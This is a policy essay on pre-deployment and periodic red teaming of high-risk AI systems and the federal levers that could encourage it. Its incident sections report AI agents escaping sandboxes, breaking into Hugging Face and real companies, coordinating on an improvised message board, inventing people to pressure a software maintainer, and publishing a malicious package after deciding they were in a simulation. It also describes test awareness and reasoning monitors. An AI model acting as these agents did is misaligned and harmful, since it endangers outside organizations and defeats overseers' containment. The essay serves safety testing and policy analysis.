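# Red teaming of high-risk AI systems before release and at intervals: the federal policy levers

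## What AI red teaming is, and why developers may do too little of it

Red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as a system's adversaries to find its weaknesses. Testers of an AI system might coax a chatbot into giving instructions it should refuse, or plant false data where a model will read it. They report what worked, and the developer (the firm that builds the model or system) tries to fix the weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. The US federal government mostly leaves developers to decide how much of this testing to do. A policy lever is a tool government could use to change that decision, such as a grant, a contract term or a legal duty.

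The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified systems, applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack them. AI developers took the term from computer security. Few of them knew it when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but by August 2023 thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON had signed up to attack eight language models, the systems behind chatbots. The White House co-hosted the event. One challenge was to make a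 model reveal a fake credit card number, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an analysis from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

### A loose term

The standard federal definition of AI red teaming is broad. The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often done in a controlled environment and with the developers. The *Glossary of Terms* from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce agency, adds that dedicated teams usually do the work using adversarial methods, and that the flaws they look for include discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behavior, and ways the system could be misused.

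Other writers define red teaming differently. Spring and Bawa wrote *AI Red Teaming* for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure. They restrict the term to evaluation by third parties, which would exclude developers' in-house red teams. Majumdar and colleagues use it more broadly, for a critical-thinking exercise that begins before anyone has written code, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. IAPS, a think tank, told NIST in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* that practitioners use the term for many distinct techniques, and asked the agency to distinguish between them.

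*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) defines red teaming as testing that imitates an adversary. This is the most useful definition because other kinds of test lack that feature. The definition also matters for law, since CSET warned regulators that a testing requirement without an agreed definition of red teaming would be open to wide interpretation. A developer might meet such a requirement by having someone type rude prompts into a chatbot for an afternoon.

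### Benchmarks, audits, penetration tests

To see how the methods differ, suppose a water utility buys an AI assistant that reads sensor data and maintenance notes and recommends chlorine doses. The utility is the operator, the party that runs the system to provide a service.

A benchmark test would ask the assistant a fixed set of questions about water chemistry and score its answers against a key. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare, but a model that has seen the answers in training can score well even if it is poor at the task. NIST launched an evaluation platform in July 2026 that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Even a score that isn't inflated by leaked answers only measures how the assistant does on ordinary questions, when nobody is trying to fool it.

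An audit checks whether records and conduct meet a written standard, for example one that requires a utility to train its staff, keep logs and get a manager's signature. A utility could meet all these requirements and still run an AI assistant that a stranger can manipulate.

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the utility's computers through weak passwords, unpatched software or badly configured equipment. CISA offers these tests and automated scans for known weaknesses on systems already in use. Both would probably find an open network port, but they could easily miss that the assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a maintenance note.

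A red team would begin with a threat model, a written statement of who might attack, what means they would have, and what they would want. Here the attacker might be a contractor with a grudge who can file maintenance notes, has no password for the control system, and wants to make the water unsafe. The team would then write notes as that contractor might and see what dose the assistant recommends. If none of the notes works, the team has shown only that it didn't find a successful attack in the time it had.

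Cyber red teams and AI red teams, the two professions closest to this work, have mostly worked separately. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the papers described a cyber team exploiting an AI component. All the AI teams had done so, but their papers reported no scanning and no conventional break-in. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge because an attacker will take whichever route is weakest. Spring and Bawa likewise treat AI testing as a branch of software testing, and point out that deadly software flaws are nothing new. In 1986 a programming error in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. Opponents of a merger think AI differs enough to need its own channels for reporting flaws and its own reward programs for finding them. They also fear that adopting the habits of cybersecurity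 would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. For the water utility, the case for merging looks stronger, since the hidden note does harm only if the surrounding software acts on it.

Pre-deployment testing takes place before a developer releases a system or an operator puts it to use. Periodic testing repeats the exercise afterwards, either on a schedule or after a specified event, such as a major update. The retest interval is the time between tests. In *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo to the incoming administration, the nonprofit research organization MITRE argued for repeated testing because systems change with every update and new vulnerabilities keep turning up. MITRE wrote that a system that has been tested and repaired is "safer" in the areas the testers looked at, not generically "safe". A third-party tester is neither the developer nor the government.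 An independent verification organization is a third-party tester that a government has approved to check AI developers.

### Two ways to define high risk

MITRE wanted independent red teaming to be mandatory for "high-risk" AI systems that federal agencies buy, but US law has no single definition of "high-risk". The term generally means an AI system whose failure or misuse could seriously harm life, rights, security or essential services. Federal policy has turned that idea into rules in two quite different ways.

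One way to identify high-risk systems is by how they are used. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, took this approach in its April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memo defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on areas such as civil rights, health and safety, or critical infrastructure (systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking whose loss would seriously harm the country). A system can qualify even if it is simple or a human signs off on each decision. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including patient diagnosis, traffic control and the safety-critical functions of infrastructure. They must test high-impact systems before use and monitor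 them afterwards, but the testing clause does not mention adversaries.

The memo applies only to federal agencies, so it doesn't cover a city utility's chlorine assistant. It also excludes AI inside national security systems. The label has also changed. The previous memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, used the categories "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. MITRE based its July 2024 proposal on those categories, and OMB replaced them nine months later.

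The other way is to look at what a model can do, regardless of how it is used. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Under Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, the director of the NSA designates as a "covered frontier model" any model whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold, according to the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define the term. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell which models pass it.

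The two definitions cover different systems. The chlorine assistant might run on a small, old model that no capability test would flag, while a frontier model that writes advertising copy would never count as high-impact. The definitions also apply to different parties, since a capability threshold puts the developer under scrutiny before release, whereas a rule about use falls on whoever decides to use the system for work involving chlorine.

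The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST, is the federal body that tests new models. Its current name, according to its NIST page, is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI. Documents with the new words therefore cover the same technology as before.

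### The developer's sum

A developer pays for a red-team test but bears only part of the harm that a missed flaw causes. If the chlorine assistant makes a town ill, the developer may lose the contract and face a lawsuit, but the residents, the hospital and the utility bear the rest. Sinha and colleagues observe that conventional cyber red teaming has mostly dealt with harm to the organization being tested, while AI systems can also do damage well beyond it. They think regulation or incentives may be needed to get sound practices adopted.

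Buyers could correct some of this by paying more for well-tested systems, but they mostly can't tell which systems those are. Two developers may both advertise a "red-teamed" product when one hired specialists for two months and the other had interns test it for an afternoon. Majumdar and colleagues note the worry that some red teaming is more performance than protection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues that people should not have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on institutional faith alone. Published government tests would help buyers, but CAISI, with $10 million a year and no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). However, NIST is taking comments on one of the center's draft evaluation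 guides until February 2027.

Competition can also discourage testing. Each week a developer spends on testing gives competitors another week to release first and sign up customers. A firm that would test if all its competitors did may decide not to be the only one.

A simple inequality puts these pressures together. A developer that looks only to its own interest will pay for a test when

p × d × L + S > C

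Here p is the chance that the system has a serious flaw, and d is the chance that the test finds the flaw in time to fix it. L is the developer's own loss if the flaw causes damage, S is any reward for testing or penalty that testing avoids, and C is the cost of testing, including the cost of delay. Many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so for those d stays low however good the testers are, unless the developer can build safeguards around the model or hold it back.

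As an illustration, suppose p is 10%, d is 50%, L is $20 million, C is $2 million, and there is no reward, so S is zero. The test is worth 0.10 × 0.50 × $20 million, or $1 million, to the developer. Because it costs $2 million, the developer skips it. If the loss to society as a whole would be $200 million, the same test is worth $10 million to society, five times its cost. With these numbers, the developer would skip any test costing between $1 million and $10 million, even though society would benefit from it.

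Large developers do run red teams, so where they fall short, it is likely to be in how thoroughly they test. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA had all published accounts of their red teams by 2023, and a firm that depends on its customers' trust has much more than $20 million to lose. If L is $60 million, the first test is worth $3 million to the developer, which is enough to justify paying for it. But if another $2 million of work would raise d from 50% to 70%, that work would be worth $4 million to society and only $1.2 million to the developer, so the developer would stop after the first test.

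Each policy lever changes a term of the inequality. Grants lower C. In the first example, with L back at $20 million, a grant would have to bring the cost below $1 million. Paying the testers may not be enough. If $1.2 million of the $2 million is business lost through delay, a grant that covers every fee still leaves the developer better off without the test. Contract terms and legal mandates raise S, because a developer that tests can sell to the government or avoid a fine. Here S would have to exceed $1 million. A mandate also reduces the business lost through delay, since rivals under the same law have to wait too. Liability raises L, which would have to exceed $40 million, but the threat of owing that much has little effect on a company with $5 million in the bank.

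The levers also differ in the quality of testing they encourage. S rewards a developer for having tested, whether or not the test was any good. Suppose a contract is worth $1.5 million to any developer that can show a red-team report. The $2 million test then leaves the developer $0.5 million ahead. A token test that costs $200,000 and has a 5% chance of catching the flaw leaves it $1.4 million ahead, so it chooses the token test. Liability reverses the order. With an L of $60 million and no contract, the thorough test leaves the developer $1 million ahead and the token test only $100,000. A contract or a mandate therefore has to specify what counts as a test in enough detail to rule out token tests.

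## How a red-team test is run, and what its result shows

To rule out tests done only for show, a contract or law has to describe the steps of a real one. The water utility with the chlorine assistant is again a useful example. The utility hires a red team to find out whether an outsider could make the assistant recommend a dangerous dose.

### The steps of an exercise

The team first writes its threat model, in which the attacker is again the contractor with a grudge who can file maintenance notes. The team and the utility then agree on the scope. Cyber red teams put this in writing as rules of engagement, which list the systems the testers may attack, what they may do to them, and whom to call if something breaks. The rules here might let the testers submit any maintenance note they like to a copy of the assistant, but forbid them to touch the real pumps.

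AI red teams seem to skip this stage, or at least they don't write about it. None of the 99 AI papers that Sinha and colleagues draw on described any work done before the attack began. Sinha and colleagues propose that testers use this stage to estimate what each AI component is worth to the organization and how likely someone is to attack it, and to consult experts on the harm in question. The utility's testers, for example, would need a chemist to tell them which doses are dangerous.

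The next choice is how much access the testers get. Testers who use only the public interface see what a customer sees, safeguards included. A developer can also switch off some safeguards, such as classifiers (separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers), so that testers can see what the underlying model would do. The deepest access includes the code, the model's written-out reasoning, and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Testers with more access usually find more problems per hour. Some models' weights are published, so attackers have them too, and the developer can't repair a copy that someone has already downloaded. For such a model, a test limited to the chat window is much easier to pass than one that gives testers the access real attackers have.

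The testers then attack the system, by hand or with automated tools. In a manual test, a person tries an attack, reads the response and adjusts, which works well but is slow and expensive. In an automated test, one program, often a language model, writes the attacks and another checks whether each response broke the rules. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes a tool called ASTRAL, which generates new attacks during the test and brought out substantially more unsafe behavior than fixed lists of attacks did. The review also cites *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which concluded that automation widens coverage but human oversight is still indispensable.

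The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a response the system should have withheld. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the rate from one session may not be repeated in the next, and they suggest averaging over many sessions. The attempts also have to fit the system. A bank's chatbot needs to be tested with attacks about banking, because a low success rate for attacks on other topics is little evidence of how well it resists those.

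Automated judges also make mistakes, and when real successes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 attempts and 10 succeed. If the judge catches nine of the 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless responses, it reports about 109 successes, of which about 100 are false alarms. The reported success rate is then about 11 times the true rate, so someone has to read the flagged responses before anyone quotes it.

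Red-team tests also have gaps in coverage. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing is in English and that most AI experts overlook insiders, which would leave out the contractor. JailBench, a Chinese-language test covered in the same review by Srivastava and colleagues, exposed serious weaknesses that tests built around English had missed.

The testers rate each successful attack by how much harm it could do and how easily someone could repeat it. A note that makes the assistant triple a dose, and that any contractor could write, goes to the top of the list, above one that only makes it garble a summary. The utility doesn't have to fix everything on the list, but it should know which problems it has chosen not to fix.

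Flaws in AI models are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, where a small change to the code is often enough. Researchers have known for more than a decade, for example, that tiny changes to a picture can fool image classifiers, but they have made little progress on a fix. For flaws like these, Sinha and colleagues recommend layers of protection around the model. The utility could add a few lines of conventional code that reject any dose above a safe limit, whatever the assistant recommends. An attack could still change the assistant's recommendation, but the unsafe dose would no longer reach the water.

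After the repair, the testers repeat the attacks that worked and try variations on them, because a fix that blocks only one wording will pass a retest that uses only that wording. They should also check that the fix hasn't caused a new problem. For example, an assistant that now ignores every note about chlorine would resist the contractor's attack but miss a real warning about a broken pump.

The report then records the threat model, the testers' access, the number and kind of attempts, what succeeded, and what the retest found. If other organizations use the same model, the testers may also have a duty to warn them. The custom in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the developer privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Sinha and colleagues expect that AI flaws with no fix will require longer delays and involve more parties.

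### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose the testers find nothing. How much should the utility relax? Let q be the probability that a flaw shows itself on any one attempt, and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them miss the flaw is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

In the developer's calculation from the previous section, this is the main factor in d, the chance that a test finds a flaw in time to fix it.

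The same expression can be used to estimate how often a flaw could appear and still be missed by a clean test. A clean run of n attempts would happen only 5% of the time if (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3, and for small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q ≈ 3/n. After n clean attempts, one can say with 95% confidence that the flaw appears less often than about 3 times in n attempts. A flaw that appears in up to about one in every 100 attempts is therefore still consistent with 300 clean attempts.

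| Clean attempts | Highest rate not ruled out (95% confidence) | Chance of catching a 1-in-10,000 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

A red-team test of 1,000 attempts has a 9.5% chance of revealing a flaw that appears once in 10,000 attempts. If a million uses of the system trigger the flaw at the same rate, it will appear about 100 times. That many bad answers may be fine for a chatbot's restaurant recommendations but probably aren't for chlorine doses.

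All of this assumes that attempts are independent and have the same q, but real attackers read each refusal and change the next attempt, so their odds improve as the attack goes on. Once something works, they can reuse it and share it with others, and the average rate over all possible attempts no longer matters much. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, another of the studies that Srivastava and colleagues review, attacks got past some widely used protective filters up to 100% of the time.

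The testers' attempts are often less independent than their number suggests. The utility learns a good deal about one idea from three hundred rewordings of it, but almost nothing about other ideas. Both problems can make the system look safer than it is, so 3/n is best read as the most reassuring conclusion the data could support.

### Testing the model, testing the system

An AI model is one part of a system that also includes the developer's instructions, the filters, the software that carries out the model's actions, and the people who act on its output. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar and colleagues argue that current practice focuses on the model and neglects the rest. They want red teaming at both the micro level, meaning the model, and the macro level, meaning the whole system. Macro-level red teaming covers seven stages, from the first idea to retirement, and includes questions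 such as how people will game the system or come to rely on it too much. Many companies attack a finished product, which is too late for some of these questions.

For the utility, a model test would show whether a misleading note can produce a bad recommendation. A system test would also check whether the pump controller accepts any number it receives and whether a tired operator approves whatever appears on the screen. Sinha and colleagues point out that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that sound controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts. A model test can therefore make the system look safer or more dangerous than it is.

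A model's behavior can depend heavily on the instructions and software around it. After its models attacked outside systems during a test, OpenAI measured the effect of this setup. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that running a model with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software could cut its tendency to compromise computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

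That figure supports Majumdar and colleagues, since a test of the bare model would give a badly wrong picture of the product. It is also a good reason to keep testing bare models. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 runs by itself and in 1 of 10,000 inside the product. A thousand runs will almost certainly expose the behavior in the bare model but will probably miss it in the product. Developers can therefore use the bare model to find what might go wrong, but a utility deciding whether to switch the assistant on needs the system test.

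### Tests that reached real systems

Several tests of bare models went wrong in the summer of 2026, and the records that followed are among the most detailed published evidence of how models behave during testing.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It ran the models with reduced safeguards in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. Copies of the models, working by themselves as agents on long tasks, found previously unknown flaws in a service connected to the sandbox and used them to escape. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the tasks. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

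The agents had also set up an improvised message board, although OpenAI intended them to work separately. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

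Impossible tasks seem to have caused much of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Many agents kept attacking after they had the answer they needed, because they had read a public description of the test and reasoned that the grader would also check how they got the answer, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't do.

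OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six runs, which made up three incidents, a model had broken into the systems of a real organization. The model's task was to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. It was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data. The two organizations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

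The behavior appeared in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the detection formula gives a 1,000-run test a 4% chance of showing the behavior at least once, and a tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. But four of the six runs came from the same scenario, the one with the shared name, so the risk was concentrated in a few badly built exercises and may have been close to zero in most of the others. Running a well-built exercise 70,000 times might still have shown nothing.

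The choice of runs to count matters just as much. A wider Anthropic review in September covered 481 million transcripts and found four cases, all in evaluations that one outside partner had built, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about one case per 120 million transcripts. Neither rate is wrong, but a reader who saw only the second would be far less worried.

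The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a much higher rate in a much smaller test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it wrote that several cases had come close to causing it.

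The results differed by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, or about 21% of the 43 runs that used it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 runs. The behavior did not occur in the 44 runs that used the other five models. By the rule above, 44 clean runs only limit the rate to about 7% for those five models pooled.

Even these percentages need careful interpretation, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, much as the OpenAI agents had done on their message board. When agents can use what earlier runs left behind, one success makes others more likely, and the formula for n independent attempts no longer applies.

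Meta made a similar disclosure on August 5. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, the company blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given one of Meta's models internet access. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) linked the breach to growing worry about whether developers can contain more capable models. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies in which agents acted against their developers' intentions, and that METR wanted the companies to log such cases and investigate the worst.

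Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in fall 2026, describes more incidents, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the incidents involved sites run by federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

### Effort and test awareness

A test can only show behavior that the testers manage to draw out of the model, a process called elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer or less capable than it is. Testers may weaken elicitation by leaving the safety filters on, withholding tools that a real attacker would have, or stopping too early. To avoid this, AISI switched off the developers' classifiers and allowed internet access, which a skilled human attacker would also have.

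A red-team result also depends on how much reasoning the agents are allowed to use. Most of the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in had used extremely large amounts of reasoning, and OpenAI found that some turned to riskier strategies as they used more. The same evaluation with a tight limit on reasoning could easily have found no problem, and a well-funded attacker can use more reasoning than the testers allowed.

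A model may also work out that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in normal use, the test makes it look safer than it is. In the Anthropic incidents, models made the opposite error. They mistook real systems for part of a test and attacked them. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026, and published the package, which fifteen real systems downloaded and ran.

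An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company but continued anyway. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic sees a possible trend toward better behavior in newer models but cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. That caution seems right, particularly because AISI's most troublesome model was Mythos 5, which is newer than Opus 4.7.

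Testers can't tell from a model's actions alone what it took to be real. They can read its reasoning, which is how Anthropic knows about the calendar. They can also rerun the test with small changes to the surroundings and see whether the behavior changes, as Anthropic has begun to do. AISI has studied its own transcripts and still describes the evidence as mixed. A red-team report that claims a model behaved well should therefore explain how the testers checked whether it had recognized that it was being tested.

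### Keeping a test contained

The incidents had different immediate causes. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, Anthropic's and Meta's went through a connection left open by mistake, and AISI had opened the connection on purpose. But in the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI tests, nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agents in time. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's reasoning but hadn't run it on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

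Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company now asks of outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. The sandbox should have no internet access by default, and the testers should confirm this before every evaluation. Before the real test, they should look for holes in the sandbox by having the model try to escape, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. They should check that each task has a solution. A live monitor should end any run that goes out of bounds and alert a person.

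Anthropic also asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the test environment is left connected by mistake. The models had instead been told "You do not have internet access", and when this turned out to be false, they treated everything they reached as part of the exercise.

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on every training run and evaluation in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. AISI is adding live monitoring and will require its testers to justify internet access each time. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has ended all live web access for its internal evaluations.

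Sealing the sandbox takes away some of the realism that made the test informative. Testers can get around this by simulating the outside world. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed training exercises that rewarded cheating, then gave it tasks in which another language model generated the response to every action it took. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies, without putting any outsider at risk. Several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. However, a model that treats an unfamiliar security certificate as proof of a simulation may also notice that another model is generating the responses, which would bring back the problem of test awareness.

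Containment also takes time and money. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models while it wrote the new rules, and OpenAI moved staff from other work to security and safety. This raises C, the cost of a test in the developer's sum, so a policy meant to increase testing has to allow for it. The policy also has to allow for containment by government testers. AISI is a well-equipped public body whose security staff contained the problem within about an hour of finding it, but its agents had been acting on the open internet since July 25, three days earlier.

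### The charge of security theater

Critics sometimes call red teaming security theater because a developer can hire testers, announce that it has done so, and then release the product as planned without making anyone safer. Majumdar and colleagues share this concern and point to two gaps. The field has no consensus on what a red-team exercise should cover or how to assess one, and without a process for tracking flaws, fixing them and checking the fixes, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise".

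The events of 2026 give the critics some support, because Anthropic and OpenAI both ran tests whose alarming results led to no changes for weeks or months. Anthropic's own transcripts contained evidence of its three incidents, the earliest from April, but the company found it only in late July, after a competitor's disclosure prompted a search. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and getting unauthorized internet access. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't grasp what this meant, and the evaluations resumed.

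Still, the tests produced records showing that a model would invent people to win an argument with a software maintainer, which a benchmark score or an audit of paperwork would not have revealed. After reading the records, the developers stopped evaluations, rebuilt sandboxes and changed how they train models. Tests that were only theater would probably not have led to these changes. The objection that red teaming is theater is strongest against tests whose results nobody has to read or act on, and a better-specified test can fix much of that problem.

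In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked standards for top-tier AI red teaming second among all priorities for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and would gain from such standards. Irregular's test environments also figured in the Anthropic and Meta incidents. RAND had independent reviewers look for bias, but the ranking is still expert opinion rather than a measurement of what such standards would achieve.

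A useful specification could be short. It could require the report to state who the imagined attacker was, whether the testers attacked the model or the whole system, which safeguards were on, how many distinct attempts the testers made, how much computing power they used, and what happened on the retest. The water utility could then at least calculate 3/n, which it can't do from a sales brochure that says only "passed red teaming" and leaves out the number of attempts.

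## How testing is expected to find weaknesses that matter for critical infrastructure

Even a well-specified red-team report only helps if someone acts on it. In critical infrastructure, whoever learns of a weakness often can't repair it. For example, a developer might discover that its new model can break into a power company's control network, but the developer doesn't own that network.

Testing can make infrastructure safer by three routes, and each depends on different people.

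| Route | What the testers attack | A typical finding | Who has to act | Where it tends to break down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model as an attacker's tool | A simulated utility, hospital or bank, using a new model | The model gets from an office computer to the pump controls | The developer, by limiting access or adding safeguards | Attackers use a different model |
| The AI system inside infrastructure | An AI system that an operator relies on, and the equipment around it | A false maintenance note makes an agent slow the pumps | The operator and its suppliers | Nobody on staff can run the test or make the repair |
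| The model as a finder of flaws | The ordinary software that infrastructure runs on, using a model | An unknown flaw in a controller's login page | The software's maker, then every operator that uses it | Old equipment gets no patch, or nobody installs it |

In 1997 the Defense Department ran Eligible Receiver 97, a classified exercise in which an NSA red team simulated coordinated attacks on US critical infrastructure and military networks, using only publicly available tools and off-the-shelf equipment. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) write in *AI Integrity* that the defenses were inadequate even against these fairly unsophisticated attacks, and that the findings led to what eventually became US Cyber Command. The result was hard to dismiss because the attacks didn't require the capabilities of a foreign intelligence service. The exercise is good evidence that a red team can change what a government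 does, but weaker evidence that testing makes utilities safer, because creating a military command doesn't fix the weaknesses in a utility's equipment.

### The model as an attacker's tool

Before release, testers can have a model try to break into a computer system. The easiest tests to build are puzzles in which the model looks for a flaw in a single program. They reveal little about the danger to a water plant, where an attacker has to get into an office computer, obtain a password, cross from the office network to the control network, and then take over the controllers that run the pumps. Government evaluators therefore also use simulated networks. AISI, the British testing institute, has built one that imitates an industrial control system.

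Testers can score such an exercise by the number of steps the model completes. A model that completes five steps out of seven has done much of an attacker's work, even if it never stops the pumps. Partial progress is also a warning because a modest improvement at each step can turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. If a model has an 80% chance of clearing each of seven steps, it completes the whole attack 0.80^7, or 21%, of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 70% of the time. Even the weaker model would give an attacker with ten independent tries about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the failures didn't alert anyone.

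A simulated network with no defenders leaves out the risk that an attacker will be discovered, so the test overstates the danger the model poses to a utility that watches its network closely. For a small utility with no security staff, the simulation may be about right. The test can also understate the danger, because a model working alone may get stuck on a step that a human expert would solve in minutes. An attacker with both the model and the expert would get through.

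If a model does well on these tests, its developer can hold it back, add filters, or give it only to vetted organizations. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Those organizations were given the model to secure their own software, under a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

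The jump in exploitation matters most for this route because exploiting a flaw, which means turning it into a working attack, has usually taken scarce skill. A utility that had planned its defenses around the earlier trend would have lost seven months of preparation.

Anthropic held a model back, and Hadas Gold of CNN reported that some other AI companies had also delayed the wide release of their most advanced models so that key partners could patch their systems first. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, although Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to volunteer their models for review.

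None of this repairs anything at the utility. It only delays attackers who would have used that particular model. Restricting the next model wouldn't have stopped the attackers described in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026), because they already had what they needed. The zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't patched, was in MONAI Label, a tool for marking up medical images. It is now on CISA's list of flaws that federal agencies must patch.

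A restriction also keeps the model away from most defenders. A large bank with its own security team is a natural candidate for a program like Glasswing, but a town's water department probably isn't. Section 2(c) of the executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, to make security tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The tools include covered frontier models "where appropriate". But a list of 400 possible flaws is of little use to a water department with nobody to read it. Such operators are more likely to benefit if their software vendors have access to the model and send them the fixes.

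### The AI system inside infrastructure

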